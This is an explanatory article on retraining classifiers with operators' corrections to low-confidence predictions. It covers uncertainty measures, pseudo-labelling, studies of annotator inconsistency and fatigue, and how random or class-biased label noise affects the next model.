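# Retraining a classifier on operators' corrections: how inconsistent labels for uncertain predictions can degrade it

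## How the loop of prediction, correction and retraining works

A classifier is a model that assigns each item to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "spam" and "legitimate" for emails. Most classifiers also compute a probability for every class, and the probability of the predicted class is the confidence score. Organisations commonly accept high-scoring predictions and send low-scoring ones to a human operator, who enters the class they think is right. Many then train the next version of the classifier on the operators' entries, often together with the old version's own confident predictions.

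O'Reilly's *Real-World Active Learning*, an industry account from the mid-2010s, describes how a team at GoDaddy used this loop to find duplicate business listings. Software matched "Joe's Pizza" with "Joe's Pizzas" on its own. The team sent harder pairs, such as "Joe's Pizza" and "Joe's Italian", to paid workers and retrained its algorithms on their answers. This method is attractive because it directs human effort to the cases where the classifier is weakest. However, operators are also most likely to disagree on those cases, and retraining on contradictory answers can make the classifier worse than it was before.

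Teams accept that risk because a classifier that isn't retrained can become less accurate as its input data changes. Azizi, Okui and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining IoT Device Identification under Concept Drift via Budget-Aware Traffic Labeling*, trained a classifier to recognise 21 types of internet-connected device from their network traffic. On data from late 2021 it reached a macro F1 of 0.974 (F1 combines precision and recall, and macro F1 is the average across classes). The score fell from about mid-2022 because firmware updates and other changes had altered the traffic, a problem engineers call concept drift. Training on freshly labelled traffic restored performance, but the two years of deployment had produced 3.38 million traffic records, far more than anyone would label by hand.

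Labelling takes a lot of money or time in other applications too. *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts TikTok's manual annotation costs at tens of millions of dollars a month. The company also updates its annotation guidelines frequently, often monthly, so a label can become outdated even though the video hasn't changed. *Iterative Human and Automated Identification of Wildlife Images* (Miao, Liu and colleagues, 2021) estimates that one expert would need about 200 working days to label a million pictures from motion-triggered cameras. The list of classes was also changing in the national park it studied in Mozambique, because leopards had recolonised the area and conservationists had reintroduced African wild dogs.

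### One pass through the loop

The classifier gives each incoming item a predicted label and a confidence score. If the score is below a preset review threshold, the system sends the item to an operator (a routed case). Otherwise, it uses the prediction without human review (an accepted case). *Sem-Detect* (2026) applies this rule to a classifier that labels peer reviews as human-written, AI-generated or refined with a language model. At a threshold of 0.80, the system accepts the predictions for 79% of the reviews, and 94.7% of those predictions are correct.

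With only two classes, engineers often express the same rule as two cut-offs on the probability of one class. Chen and colleagues accept a video's label when the probability of a violation is above an upper limit or below a lower one, and people label everything in between. The factory inspection scheme of Rožanec, Montini and colleagues (2023), in *Human in the AI loop via xAI and Active Learning*, works the same way. It classes a product as good or defective if the score is high enough, and sends it to a human inspector if the score is uncertain.

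The operator now enters a class for the routed case. This entry is the operator label, and it counts as a correction only if it changes the prediction. In TikTok's simpler workflow, one operator's label is final if it agrees with the model's prediction. If it disagrees, a second operator is brought in and a majority vote decides the label. In other systems, another model does most of the operator's labeling. *A Classifier That Teaches Itself* (Răduță, Velicu and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial document classifier that sends its low-confidence pages to a large language model and leaves only the hardest of those to people. The paper gives 15–25% of pages as the usual share sent to the language model, but the share was about 40% in its own experiment, which began with a deliberately weak classifier.

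Next the team assembles a training set. It can use the operator labels alone or add the accepted cases, using the classifier's predictions in place of true labels. It must also decide how much past data to include. *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining* (2025) distinguishes retraining on the full history from retraining on a sliding window, which keeps only the newest data.

Finally, the team trains and deploys a new model, either on a fixed schedule or when a monitoring tool detects drift. According to *When to Retrain* (2026), production systems commonly default to a fixed schedule, and the old model keeps making predictions until the new one is deployed. One full cycle is called a retraining round. The new model then scores the next batch of items, and its scores determine which items the operators see. From the second round on, the classifier's scores therefore partly determine its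 own training data.

### A worked illustration

In a hypothetical example, a company's classifier handles 10,000 items a week. The company sends 20% of them to operators, and the classifier's predictions are wrong for 30% of those. The company accepts the predictions for the other 80%, and 2.5% of those are wrong.

| | Items | Prediction right | Prediction wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routed cases | 2,000 | 1,400 | 600 |
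| Accepted cases | 8,000 | 7,800 | 200 |
| All items | 10,000 | 9,200 | 800 |

The classifier's overall error rate is 8%, and three quarters of its errors are in the 20% of items that operators see. If the operators made no mistakes, they would confirm 1,400 predictions and correct 600. The company's output for the week would still contain 200 errors, or 2%, all among the accepted cases.

The routed share is realistic. Miao and colleagues routed 21.3% of a new batch of 623,333 wildlife images, and *Sem-Detect* routes 21% at the threshold above. The 2.5% error rate among accepted cases is optimistic. When two experts checked a random 1,000 of the accepted wildlife images, they agreed with the classifier on 88.6%, which puts the error rate above 11%. *Sem-Detect* has an error rate of 5.3% among accepted cases.

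### Three measures of uncertainty

A system that routes uncertain items needs a measure of uncertainty, and three are in common use. *Sem-Detect* provides an example prediction for comparing them, with scores of 0.51 for AI-generated, 0.48 for human-written and 0.01 for refined.

Least confidence uses only the top class's probability. It usually equals one minus that probability, here 1 − 0.51 = 0.49, and a larger value means more uncertainty. Ranking items by top-class probability, lowest first, gives the same order as ranking them by least confidence, highest first.

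The margin is the gap between the two highest probabilities, 0.51 − 0.48 = 0.03. A small margin means a near tie.

Entropy takes in every class:

$$H = -\sum_j p_j \ln p_j$$

For this prediction, the three terms are 0.343, 0.352 and 0.046, so H ≈ 0.74. The maximum for three classes is ln 3 ≈ 1.10, when each class has probability one third.

The choice of uncertainty measure affects which predictions get reviewed. In an invented example, one prediction has probabilities of 0.51, 0.48 and 0.01, and another has 0.51, 0.25 and 0.24. Least confidence scores them equally because their highest probabilities are the same. The second prediction is much less uncertain by margin (0.26 against 0.03) but more uncertain by entropy (1.03 against 0.74). A team that worries about confusion between two particular classes will probably prefer margin, while entropy picks out items for which the classifier has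 no good candidate.

All three depend on the probabilities being meaningful, and they can fail badly on items outside the known classes. Miao and colleagues tested this by withholding 14 image categories from the classifier's initial training. The ordinary confidence score flagged only 59.3% of those images as uncertain. An alternative score, computed from the network's raw outputs after extra training on unfamiliar images, flagged 90.1%.

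### Operator labels and pseudo-labels together

In supervised training, every example has a label from outside the model. Semi-supervised training combines a smaller labelled set with a larger unlabelled one. The loop is semi-supervised when it reuses accepted cases. Operators label the items the classifier is uncertain about, and the classifier's own predictions, called pseudo-labels, serve as labels for the confident ones. In the illustration above, a week's training set would contain 2,000 operator labels and 8,000 pseudo-labels, and 200 of the pseudo-labels would be wrong.

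The canonical version comes from Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Cost-Effective Active Learning for Deep Image Classification*. Earlier active learning, the general name for methods that choose which items people should label, used only the uncertain items and ignored the rest. Wang and colleagues objected that a few hard images are too little for a deep neural network, which has to form its own visual features as well as draw boundaries between classes. The confident majority could supply the volume at no labelling cost. Their algorithm, known as CEAL, runs as follows:

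1. People label a few randomly drawn images of each class, and the network trains on them.
2. The network scores all unlabelled images. People label the K most uncertain, by any of the three measures, and these images join the labelled set permanently.
3. Every remaining image whose entropy lies below a threshold δ receives its predicted class as a pseudo-label.
4. At set intervals the network trains further on both groups.
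5. The algorithm erases the pseudo-labels, returns those images to the unlabelled pool, lowers δ and goes back to step 2.

Step 4 minimises the usual classification loss,

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(y_i \mid x_i),$$

where $x_i$ is an image, $y_i$ its label from either source, and N the number of images in both groups. A pseudo-label carries exactly as much weight as a human one.

Steps 3 and 5 contain the safeguards. For a dataset of celebrity faces, Wang and colleagues started δ at 0.05, which only images with a top probability above about 0.99 can meet. Images that are neither uncertain enough for a person to label nor certain enough for a pseudo-label are left for a later round. The paper's introduction describes moving from easy images to harder ones, but the printed formula makes admission stricter each time. Because the pseudo-labels are temporary, a later, better model can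 assign a different class to the same image, although the earlier mistake has already influenced the network's weights. A company that permanently keeps its accepted predictions as training data loses this protection, so confident mistakes persist from round to round.

In the experiments, CEAL needed human labels for 63% of the training images to reach 91.5% accuracy on the faces, compared with 81% for another active-learning method and 99% for random labelling. The pseudo-labels were wrong less than 3% of the time on faces and less than 5.5% on a set of everyday objects. Combining pseudo-labels with randomly chosen human labels improved the classifier about as much as uncertainty-based selection without pseudo-labels, and using both worked better than either. *General Hazard Detection* (2026) uses the same design, with people labelling the uncertain samples and pseudo-labels covering the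 rest before each retraining.

### An early test of partial review

CEAL left open how much the human's work matters once pseudo-labels are added. *Applying Cooperative Machine Learning to Speed Up the Annotation of Social Signals* (Wagner, Baur and colleagues, 2018) tested this on recorded conversations. Its classifier sorted 40-millisecond slices of audio into speech, breathing, silence and "fillers" such as "um" and "uh-huh". When trained on all twelve hand-labelled sessions, the classifier reached an average recall of 78.1% across the four classes.

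They then treated only some of the sessions as labelled. Training on six labelled sessions gave a recall of 76.3%. Adding the classifier's unreviewed predictions for the other six raised it only to 76.4%. When they also corrected the wrong predictions among those with confidence below 0.5, recall rose to 77.1%. This required inspecting 27% of the predicted slices and changing 9%, so one in three inspected predictions was wrong, close to the 30% in the illustration. Raising the threshold to 0.75 gave a recall of 78.0%, nearly the same as with all the sessions labelled, but required inspecting 45% of the slices and changing 14%.

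Retraining on unreviewed predictions raised recall from 67.2% to 70.1% when training started from one labelled session, but lowered it from 72.3% to 70.5% when training started from two. Wagner and colleagues compare the procedure to asking a student to revise his own test without pointing out any mistakes. That comparison fits most of their results but is harder to reconcile with CEAL, where pseudo-labels did help. This may be partly because CEAL added only predictions it scored as nearly certain to the training set, whereas Wagner and colleagues added every prediction, including the doubtful ones.

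They estimated a saving of about 3.5 hours of work out of 9.4, with a loss of one percentage point. However, no operator reviewed anything in this test. The corrections came from the existing manual labels, so every inspected slice ended up with the reference answer.

### Operators who never err

The same assumption runs through much of the formal analysis. Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, ask where a team should place its two cut-offs when it can afford only so many reviews. Let p be the probability that an item belongs to the positive class, and suppose the classifier is well calibrated, so that of all items scored 0.95, 95% really are positive. Without review, the best guess is wrong with probability min(p, 1 − p). Muric and Minton assume a perfect reviewer, so a review removes all of that risk. Its value is therefore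 min(p, 1 − p), which peaks at p = 0.5, and a team that wants the highest accuracy should review the items nearest to 0.5 until the budget runs out. (For F1 the best region shifts and can be lopsided.)

In their simulations, with scores clustered near 0 and 1, reviewing 20% of items gives an F1 of at most about 0.93, and further review improves it by less and less. On scores from their record-matching system, they report an F1 above 0.985 with under 3% of pairs reviewed. They had no true labels for those pairs, so they calculated this F1 from the scores, assuming calibration and perfect reviewers, rather than measuring what reviewers achieved.

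Muric and Minton acknowledge this and leave imperfect reviewers to future work. As a first extension, if an operator errs with probability e, the value of a review drops to min(p, 1 − p) − e. For an item with p = 0.95, an operator who errs 10% of the time replaces a 5% risk of error with a 10% risk. In the illustration, operators who got 10% of the routed cases wrong would add 200 errors to the 200 already among the accepted cases, raising the week's error rate from 2% to 4%. If the company retrains on every case, the 400 errors all go into the next model's training set.

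An error rate of 10% is not a pessimistic assumption. *An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations* (Totakura, Singh and colleagues, 2026) notes that conventional active learning treats labellers as infallible. The crowd workers hired for that study averaged between 56% and 79% accuracy on three text-classification tasks. In an evaluation by Chen and colleagues, purely manual labelling of sexually suggestive videos at TikTok had an F1 score of just 0.730. Assuming a constant e is probably too optimistic as well, because highly uncertain items typically have more label noise (wrong labels in the training data), according to *Active Learning with Imperfect Labels* (2025). Yet researchers have rarely studied active learning under such noise, according to *Active Learning with a Noisy Annotator* (2025).

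Imperfect labels can still improve a classifier. In Răduță and colleagues' document-classifier experiment on news articles, language models stood in for operators and were right on 83–84% of the uncertain test articles. The classifier alone was right on only about 42% of them, judging by the published figures. After retraining on labels from the same language models, the classifier's accuracy without their help at prediction time rose from 66.1% to 71.8%. It had initially been trained on only 300 examples per class, which left plenty of room for improvement.

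## Why operators label the same uncertain case differently

Operators' labels can differ for several reasons, which a single error rate does not distinguish. Suppose two operators compare the listings "Joe's Pizza" and "Joe's Italian", and one enters "duplicate" while the other enters "different". One may have clicked the wrong button after hours of the same task. One may know the restaurant trade better. They may disagree about whether a restaurant that has changed its name is still the same business. One may have become stricter since last week, after seeing a run of false matches. Or the listings may not contain enough information to decide, so either answer is reasonable.

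All of these produce inconsistency, meaning that the same or equivalent items get different labels from different operators, or from one operator at different times. A company that sends each case to only one operator can easily miss this, because nobody compares two operators' labels for the same case. The disagreement then enters the training set as similar items with contradictory labels.

### Variation and error

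*Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (Gruber, Alber and colleagues, 2025) divides differences between labels into noise and signal. The noise is annotation error, such as a wrong click. The signal is human label variation, which is plausible because the item is ambiguous or the judgement is subjective. For example, two careful people can disagree about whether a joke is offensive without either making a mistake.

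Conventional active learning can't represent this second kind of difference, because it assumes that every item has exactly one true label. It also assumes that labellers are infallible, but allowing for operator errors leaves the first assumption in place, since an error is a departure from the true label. Gruber and colleagues reject both assumptions for many language tasks. They would consider labelling a pair of listings 0.6 duplicate and 0.4 not duplicate, rather than choosing one label, if six out of ten careful operators would call the pair duplicates.

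Telling legitimate variation from error is difficult in practice. Gruber and colleagues point out that researchers usually reason in a circle, taking disagreement as evidence that a task is subjective and then using the supposed subjectivity to explain the disagreement. Most of the work they review avoids the problem by treating all disagreement as noise or all of it as legitimate.

A company can remove some of the variation in operators' labels by setting a rule. Grgić-Hlača, Ali and colleagues (2024), in *(De)Noise*, note that differences between people's decisions can carry useful information about their knowledge and values, but that insurers and credit-rating agencies expect identical cases to get similar treatment whoever handles them. The owner of a business directory can seek the same consistency by ruling that a renamed restaurant at the same address is a duplicate. That rule makes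 one answer right by convention, but it doesn't help when the listings omit the address.

### Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure of consistency is the percentage of items on which two operators agree. This can mislead, because two people who label at random also agree some of the time, and they agree more often when one class is very common. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

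Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the two operators labeled cases independently, each using the classes in the same proportions as in their actual labels. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

Suppose two operators agree on 85% of items and each calls half of them positive. Chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, so kappa is 0.35/0.50 = 0.70. If they still agree on 85% but each calls 90% of items positive, chance agreement rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa falls to 0.03/0.18, or about 0.17.

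The low figure reflects a real problem with the rare class. In the second case, both operators call 82.5% of the items positive and 2.5% negative, and they disagree on the other 15%. This means 17.5% of the items are labelled negative by at least one operator, but only one in seven of those are labelled negative by both. A classifier meant to find the negatives would learn from very contradictory examples.

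Versions of kappa make this correction differently. Randolph's version fixes chance agreement at one divided by the number of classes, so it would give 0.70 in both examples. Krippendorff's alpha also runs from 0 at chance to 1 at perfect agreement, and can handle more than two operators and sets of labels that partly overlap. Comparing values across studies that use different measures is therefore risky.

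Agreement statistics such as kappa don't measure correctness. Two operators who misread a class in the same way can have a kappa of 1. Showing people a prediction can also make them agree more. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues found that machine advice made people's estimates of apartment prices more consistent with one another.

### Slips, fatigue and workload

The clearest evidence of slips comes from medical imaging. In *Deep learning with attention supervision for automated motion artefact detection*, Zhang, Hann and colleagues (2020) used 2,568 heart scans in which an experienced operator had marked whether motion had spoiled the image of each of six segments of the heart wall. They trained a neural network on the operator's scores for some of the scans and had it score the rest, repeating this with different groups of scans until it had scored them all. The network and the operator agreed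 on all six segments in 79% of the scans.

A second expert then rescored the disputed 21% without seeing the earlier scores. This expert agreed with the network 83.0% of the time and with the first operator 61.2%. Because each score is a yes or a no, those figures imply that the expert agreed with the network on about seven in ten of the disputed scores. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the first operator's attention had lapsed during a long, repetitive job. The second expert had an advantage, with far fewer scans to score and the knowledge that they were disputed. There was also no independent way to establish the correct scores, so some of the apparent errors may be differences of opinion between two specialists.

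Fatigue can also build up over weeks. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) had three native Setswana-speaking students label the sentiment of 3,565 tweets. After a short training set, the students worked through seven batches. Their agreement (Randolph's kappa) fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last, with the sharpest drop, from 0.82 to 0.64, between the fourth and fifth. In the later batches, two of the students increasingly entered the same label several times in a row, which may mean they were labelling without paying much attention.

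The best predictor of agreement was the time between the first and last student's label for the same tweet. Labeling speed didn't explain the decline in agreement. The median time between labels fell from about 20 seconds in training to under 9 seconds by the sixth batch, but the largest speed-up came while agreement was still high.

| Time between first and last label | Tweets | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
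| Under 1 minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1–60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| Over 1 day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

The students chose from five labels, so chance agreement is 20%. The top and bottom rows correspond to raw agreement of about 98% and 72%.

This is a correlation, and it is not obvious how a delay between two people's labels could change either label. Workload is a plausible common cause. The fifth batch coincided with tests and deadlines at the students' university, and the last overlapped with their end-of-semester preparation. Busy students would spread the work over more days and probably pay less attention to it. The delays were also longest late in the project, averaging under a day in the first two batches and over 20 days in the last, so their effect is hard to separate from that of boredom.

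The 0.98 figure may also be unreliable. Three people who labeled the same tweet within the same minute may have been talking to each other, even though the protocol called for independent work. If so, part of the 33-point gap comes from their discussion and not from differences in concentration.

### Skill and practice

Even attentive operators differ in skill, and their skill changes as they work. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) asked 25 people to identify 20 techniques of social influence, such as flattery, in AI-generated dialogues. Ten were psychologists or communication experts, and the others were teachers, parents and adolescents. Each person labelled 30 dialogues, then about 175 others over two weeks, then the original 30 again from scratch.

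On average, the annotators repeated only 65% of their first-round technique labels in the second round. The experts were more consistent with their own earlier labels than the non-experts, with a mean alpha of 0.51 against 0.39. The experts also agreed with one another more, at 0.38 in the first round and 0.41 in the second, while the non-experts stayed at about 0.29.

Some of the changes seem to reflect learning. The total number of labels barely changed, from 1,821 to 1,816, but people used the vague category "liking" 25% less often, replacing it with more specific ones. They kept the label "flattery" about three quarters of the time, since flattery is easy to spot, but kept "liking" only 41% of the time.

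Markiewicz and colleagues then tested whether the later labels were more useful to a model. They gave 30 labelled dialogues as examples to the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 and measured the overlap between its answers and reference labels on a scale from 0 to 1. It scored 0.536 with second-round examples and 0.521 with first-round ones. A smaller model scored 0.275 when fine-tuned on second-round labels and 0.268 on first-round ones. These gains are slight, and the same annotators had produced the reference labels between the two rounds. The second-round examples may have helped because the annotators' habits had settled by then, even if those habits were no better.

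As operators improve, their labels become inconsistent with their earlier ones. A company that trains a classifier on an operator's labels from both the first and sixth months is training it on two standards, even if the operator was careful throughout.

### Unclear definitions and shifting standards

Operators can interpret the same instruction differently and never find out. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, observed nine practitioners grading a language model's outputs as good or bad. In the standard task, the model had to list the people, companies and other named entities in a set of tweets. Everyone had a rule against hashtags in the output. One participant took this to mean that the model should leave Nike out if the tweet said "#Nike", while another wanted Nike listed without the hash sign. The two would therefore grade the output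 "Nike" differently.

Unlike accidental errors, differences in how operators interpret a definition don't average out over an operator's work. Someone who reads a definition narrowly will leave every borderline case out of that category, and if this person handles most of the queue, the training set will be skewed the same way.

Written rules reduce these disagreements but don't eliminate them. Under the Setswana project's guidelines, a factual report of a negative event was neutral and explicit criticism was negative. Pairs of students still disagreed over negative versus neutral 1,448 times, compared with 420 times for positive versus neutral. Political commentary in Setswana is often indirect or ironic, according to Abdulmumin and colleagues. An ironic statement of fact doesn't clearly fit either definition.

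People can also change how they interpret a rule while applying it. In the study by Shankar and colleagues, two of the nine practitioners began by rejecting any output that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns. Five of the nine reinterpreted a criterion in this way or wanted to add new ones. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift and think it is partly unavoidable, because people need criteria to grade outputs but discover their criteria by grading.

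One participant twice gave an output a bad grade to stay consistent with earlier grades, despite not believing it was bad. This would have raised any measure of self-agreement while making the labels a less accurate record of what the participant thought.

People in these short sessions were free to invent their own criteria, while operators with a fixed list of classes have less room to improvise. But operators work for months rather than an hour, and the uncertain cases routed to them are the ones most likely to require interpreting a definition.

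### Disagreeing with oneself

Researchers can test directly whether a person's standards shift by giving them the same item again, but they seldom do. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on computational linguistics and found 56 that reported how well annotators agreed with themselves.

Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023), in *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, asked 22 bilingual crowd workers to label 96 short texts as hateful or not, then to label them again two to eight weeks later. Half of the texts changed language between rounds, from English to German or the reverse, but this did not lower consistency. The workers repeated their earlier label 74.5% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.49. A person who gave their usual answer to each text 85% of the time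 and the opposite answer otherwise would repeat themselves at the same rate, since 0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745.

Individual workers' rates ranged from 20.0% to 91.6%. On a two-way choice, 20% is far worse than random guessing, so that worker probably mixed up the answer options or took the definition to mean its opposite.

*Consistency is Key* extends the test to four language tasks, with 16 workers, 50 texts per task and a gap of two weeks. The workers agreed with themselves on 74.2% of items and with one another on 66.7%. Self-agreement was only 80.5% even on the most stable task, a grammatical judgement that researchers usually regard as objective. Abercrombie and colleagues picked texts on which earlier annotators had disagreed, so the figures are too low for ordinary items but possibly about right for the cases that reach an operator.

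How often people agree with each other and how often they repeat their own answers might together show why they disagree. If people differ from one another but each sticks to their own answer, the item is probably subjective. If they also contradict themselves, it is probably ambiguous or difficult. To check this, two researchers sorted the texts into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward. The researchers agreed poorly with each other (kappa between 0.02 and 0.47, depending on the task), and their categories did not account for either kind of agreement. Variation and error are clearly different in principle, but this attempt to tell them apart using agreement rates failed.

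Even experts can label the same case differently at different times. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues cite research in which pathologists assessed the same biopsies twice, and the two sets of assessments had a correlation of only 0.61. *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026) reports a more extreme example. On three occasions, five weeks to ten months apart, one expert divided the same three Sumerian myths into segments and assigned each segment one of seven narrative functions, such as "disruption" or "return". Kappa for the labels was between 0.17 and 0.29, although the expert placed the segment boundaries much more consistently (0.47 to 0.73).

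Interpreting myths is very different from sorting invoices, and this evidence comes from a single expert. But the expert had devised the labelling scheme, so unfamiliarity with the classes can't explain the changes. In two of the myths, the expert tended to assign much the same sequence of functions each time but start them one step earlier or later, as if the categories were clear and only the borders between them moved.

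### Whether the classifier's hard cases are hard for people too

A classifier can be uncertain because it was trained on too few similar items, or because the item falls between categories that people can't clearly separate either. The confidence score doesn't distinguish between these two causes. Operator review works well for the first. For example, a classifier with no leopards in its training data may well be uncertain about a photograph of one, but a wildlife expert will recognize it. If the item itself is ambiguous, the operator may do little better than the classifier.

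Gruber and colleagues consider ordinary entropy-based selection unsuitable for tasks where people plausibly differ. In such tasks, the correct prediction may be a spread of probabilities across several classes, so high entropy doesn't show that the prediction needs correcting. A system that routes by entropy will still keep sending those items to people for a single label. One alternative they describe is to predict how much annotators will disagree about each item, then select the items where that prediction and the classifier's uncertainty differ most. The objection is much weaker where most of the uncertain items are merely unfamiliar to the classifier.

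There is little direct evidence on how far the two kinds of difficulty overlap. In the Setswana project, agreement was the same (kappa 0.757) for tweets that a language-identification program had trouble recognising as Setswana and for the rest. But that program was uncertain about the tweets' language, not their sentiment.

*Implementing Active Learning in Cybersecurity* (Chung, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports a closer test with ten analysts at a large financial services company. The analysts looked for employees who might be leaking data by email. They could see subject lines, attachment names and some sender details but, for privacy reasons, not the messages or attached files. In each of eight rounds, an analyst labelled 20 emails as anomalous or normal and rated their own confidence from 0 to 10. The classifier had picked 14 of the emails as the most likely anomalies and three because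 its predictions for them were the least certain. The other three were chosen at random.

Chung and colleagues cross the analyst's certainty with the classifier's:

| | Classifier uncertain | Classifier certain |
|---|---|---|
| **Analyst certain** | Most information gained | Conflicting knowledge, so someone must establish the truth |
| **Analyst uncertain** | Noisy labels | Misleading labels |

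The four outcomes in this table come from reasoning and were not measured. If a system sends operators only low-confidence predictions, all of its cases fall in the left-hand column, so its value depends on how many of them are in the top row.

The results suggest that many fall in the bottom one. The analysts tended to be less confident about emails for which the classifier's predictions were uncertain, and their confidence about those emails varied much more. This comparison covers only the five analysts who jointly trained one model, and only the emails they labelled anomalous. It also measures their confidence rather than their accuracy.

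Agreement among the five analysts was fairly low and tended to fall over the eight rounds. They received no feedback and did not consult one another, and Chung and colleagues suspect that some of them lost motivation. The agreement figure covers all 20 emails in each round, so we can't tell from it whether the uncertain ones caused most of the disagreement. The analysts also often disagreed with the classifier's confident choices, labelling only 16% of its top-ranked emails anomalous in the first round and 31% in the last.

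Some of the analysts' doubt arose because they did not have clearance to open the emails and attachments. A separate team that did have clearance prepared the labels for the test set. Many of the uncertain emails therefore probably had a right answer that the analysts could not check, and better access would have improved those labels more than more careful analysts would have.

Chung and colleagues also examined whether an analyst's confidence predicted how much the classifier improved in the following round. The correlation was strong for one analyst (r = 0.83) but weak and not statistically significant for the other models combined (r = 0.24). With only eight rounds, even the strong result is tentative, and a team would have to check each analyst's record before using their stated confidence to separate informative labels from noisy ones.

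## What inconsistent labels do to the next model

Suppose the company from the earlier illustration retrains on its whole week of cases, using 2,000 operator labels and 8,000 pseudo-labels. Let r be the share of cases it routes to operators, h the operators' error rate on those cases, and c the classifier's error rate on the accepted ones. The share of wrong labels in the training batch is then

$$r h + (1 - r)\,c$$

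With r = 20%, h = 15% and c = 2.5%, this comes to 3% + 2% = 5%. An error rate of 15% is believable for hard cases, since it would be enough to explain how often crowd workers contradicted themselves in the hate-speech study by Abercrombie and colleagues.

Without review, the company would have to train on the classifier's predictions for the routed cases, 30% of which are wrong. The share of wrong labels would then be 6% + 2% = 8%. The accepted cases contribute the same 2% either way, so review reduces the number of wrong labels exactly when h is below the classifier's 30% error rate on the routed cases.

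| Operators' error rate on routed cases | Wrong operator labels | Wrong labels in the whole batch |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 2% |
| 15% | 300 | 5% |
| 30% (break-even) | 600 | 8% |
| 40% | 800 | 10% |

The crowd workers whom Totakura and colleagues hired fell on both sides of the break-even line, depending on the task.

At h = 30%, operator review leaves as many wrong labels as pseudo-labeling does, but it could still lead to a better next model. A wrong pseudo-label repeats a mistake the classifier already makes, so training on it reinforces the mistake. Operators who are wrong equally often will probably be wrong about different cases, and some of their errors may cancel out. Even so, review would be an expensive way to get that improvement.

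The table compares two ways of labelling the same batch. It doesn't show whether to deploy the new model or keep the old one. A model trained on labels that are 5% wrong won't necessarily do better than the old model, which gets 8% of cases wrong. Its error rate could be well under 5% or well over 8%, depending largely on how the wrong labels are distributed.

### Errors that cancel out

The simplest case has two classes and a fixed probability ρ, below one half, that any given label is the opposite of the truth. Engineers call this random classification noise. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, explains why a learner can cope with it. Take a classifier whose true error rate is R. It will disagree with a noisy label if it is wrong and the label is right, which has probability R(1 − ρ), or if it is right and the label is wrong, which has probability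 (1 − R)ρ. Together these give

$$\text{disagreement} = \rho + (1 - 2\rho)R$$

If ρ is 15%, a classifier with a true error rate of 5% will disagree with 18.5% of the labels, and one with a true error rate of 10% will disagree with 22%. The better classifier still disagrees less, but the gap shrinks from 5 points to 3.5. With enough data, a training procedure that minimises disagreement with the labels will therefore choose the same classifier as it would with perfect labels, so the classifier can become more accurate than the people who labelled its training data.

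The cost is in the quantity of labels. Sampling error falls with the square root of the number of labels, so detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many. Random noise shrinks every gap by a factor of 1 − 2ρ, and the number of labels needed for a given guarantee rises by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1 - 2\rho)^2}$$

Diochnos credits this result to Angluin and Laird, who introduced the noise model in 1988. The factor is about 2 at ρ = 15%, 6.25 at 30% and 25 at 40%. By this measure, the company's 2,000 operator labels are equivalent to about 980 perfect ones if operators err 15% of the time, and 320 if they err 30%. These figures come from a bound that guarantees success, so they are a rule of thumb rather than a forecast.

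For a team of operators with different error rates, *Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise* (2019) applies the same factor to their average error rate. It also calculates how many labels are needed when several workers label each item and the majority label is used. The total is about the same as without voting, or slightly higher, because cleaner labels reduce the number of items needed but each item takes several labels.

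Random noise also changes the confidence scores. If p is the true probability that an item is positive, a model that learns accurately from noisy labels will estimate

$$\tilde p = (1 - 2\rho)\,p + \rho$$

An item with p = 0.5 keeps its score, so the boundary between the classes stays where it was. All other scores move towards 0.5. At ρ = 15%, an item that is certainly positive scores 0.85, and one with p = 0.93 scores 0.80. A company that trained on such labels and kept its review threshold at 0.80 would start sending operators cases that a model trained on clean labels would have accepted, even though the new model's decisions were just as good.

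All this assumes plenty of data and a model flexible enough to fit it. With only a few hundred labels, random errors can shift the boundary too, though not in a predictable direction.

### Errors that move the boundary

Now suppose the operators comparing business listings are cautious. They miss 25% of the real duplicates but wrongly label only 5% of distinct pairs as duplicates. If half of the pairs are duplicates, their overall error rate is still 15%, but the effect on the next model is very different.

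Poyiadzi, Twomey and colleagues (2021), in *Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Label Noise*, give the general formula. If α is the share of positives that operators label negative, and β the share of negatives that they label positive, then

$$\tilde p = (1 - \alpha - \beta)\,p + \beta$$

Here that is 0.70p + 0.05. The new model calls a pair a duplicate when its estimate is above 0.50, which requires

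$$p > \frac{0.50 - 0.05}{0.70} \approx 0.64$$

The cut-off has moved from 0.50 to 0.64. A pair with a 60% chance of being a duplicate now scores 0.47, so the model classifies it as different. More labels won't fix this, because they will only make the model learn the wrong cut-off more precisely. If operators missed 25% of duplicates but never labelled a different pair as a duplicate, the cut-off would be 0.67.

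Careful labelers can make errors like these by consistently reading the definition narrowly, or by habitually entering the more common class whenever the listings are unclear.

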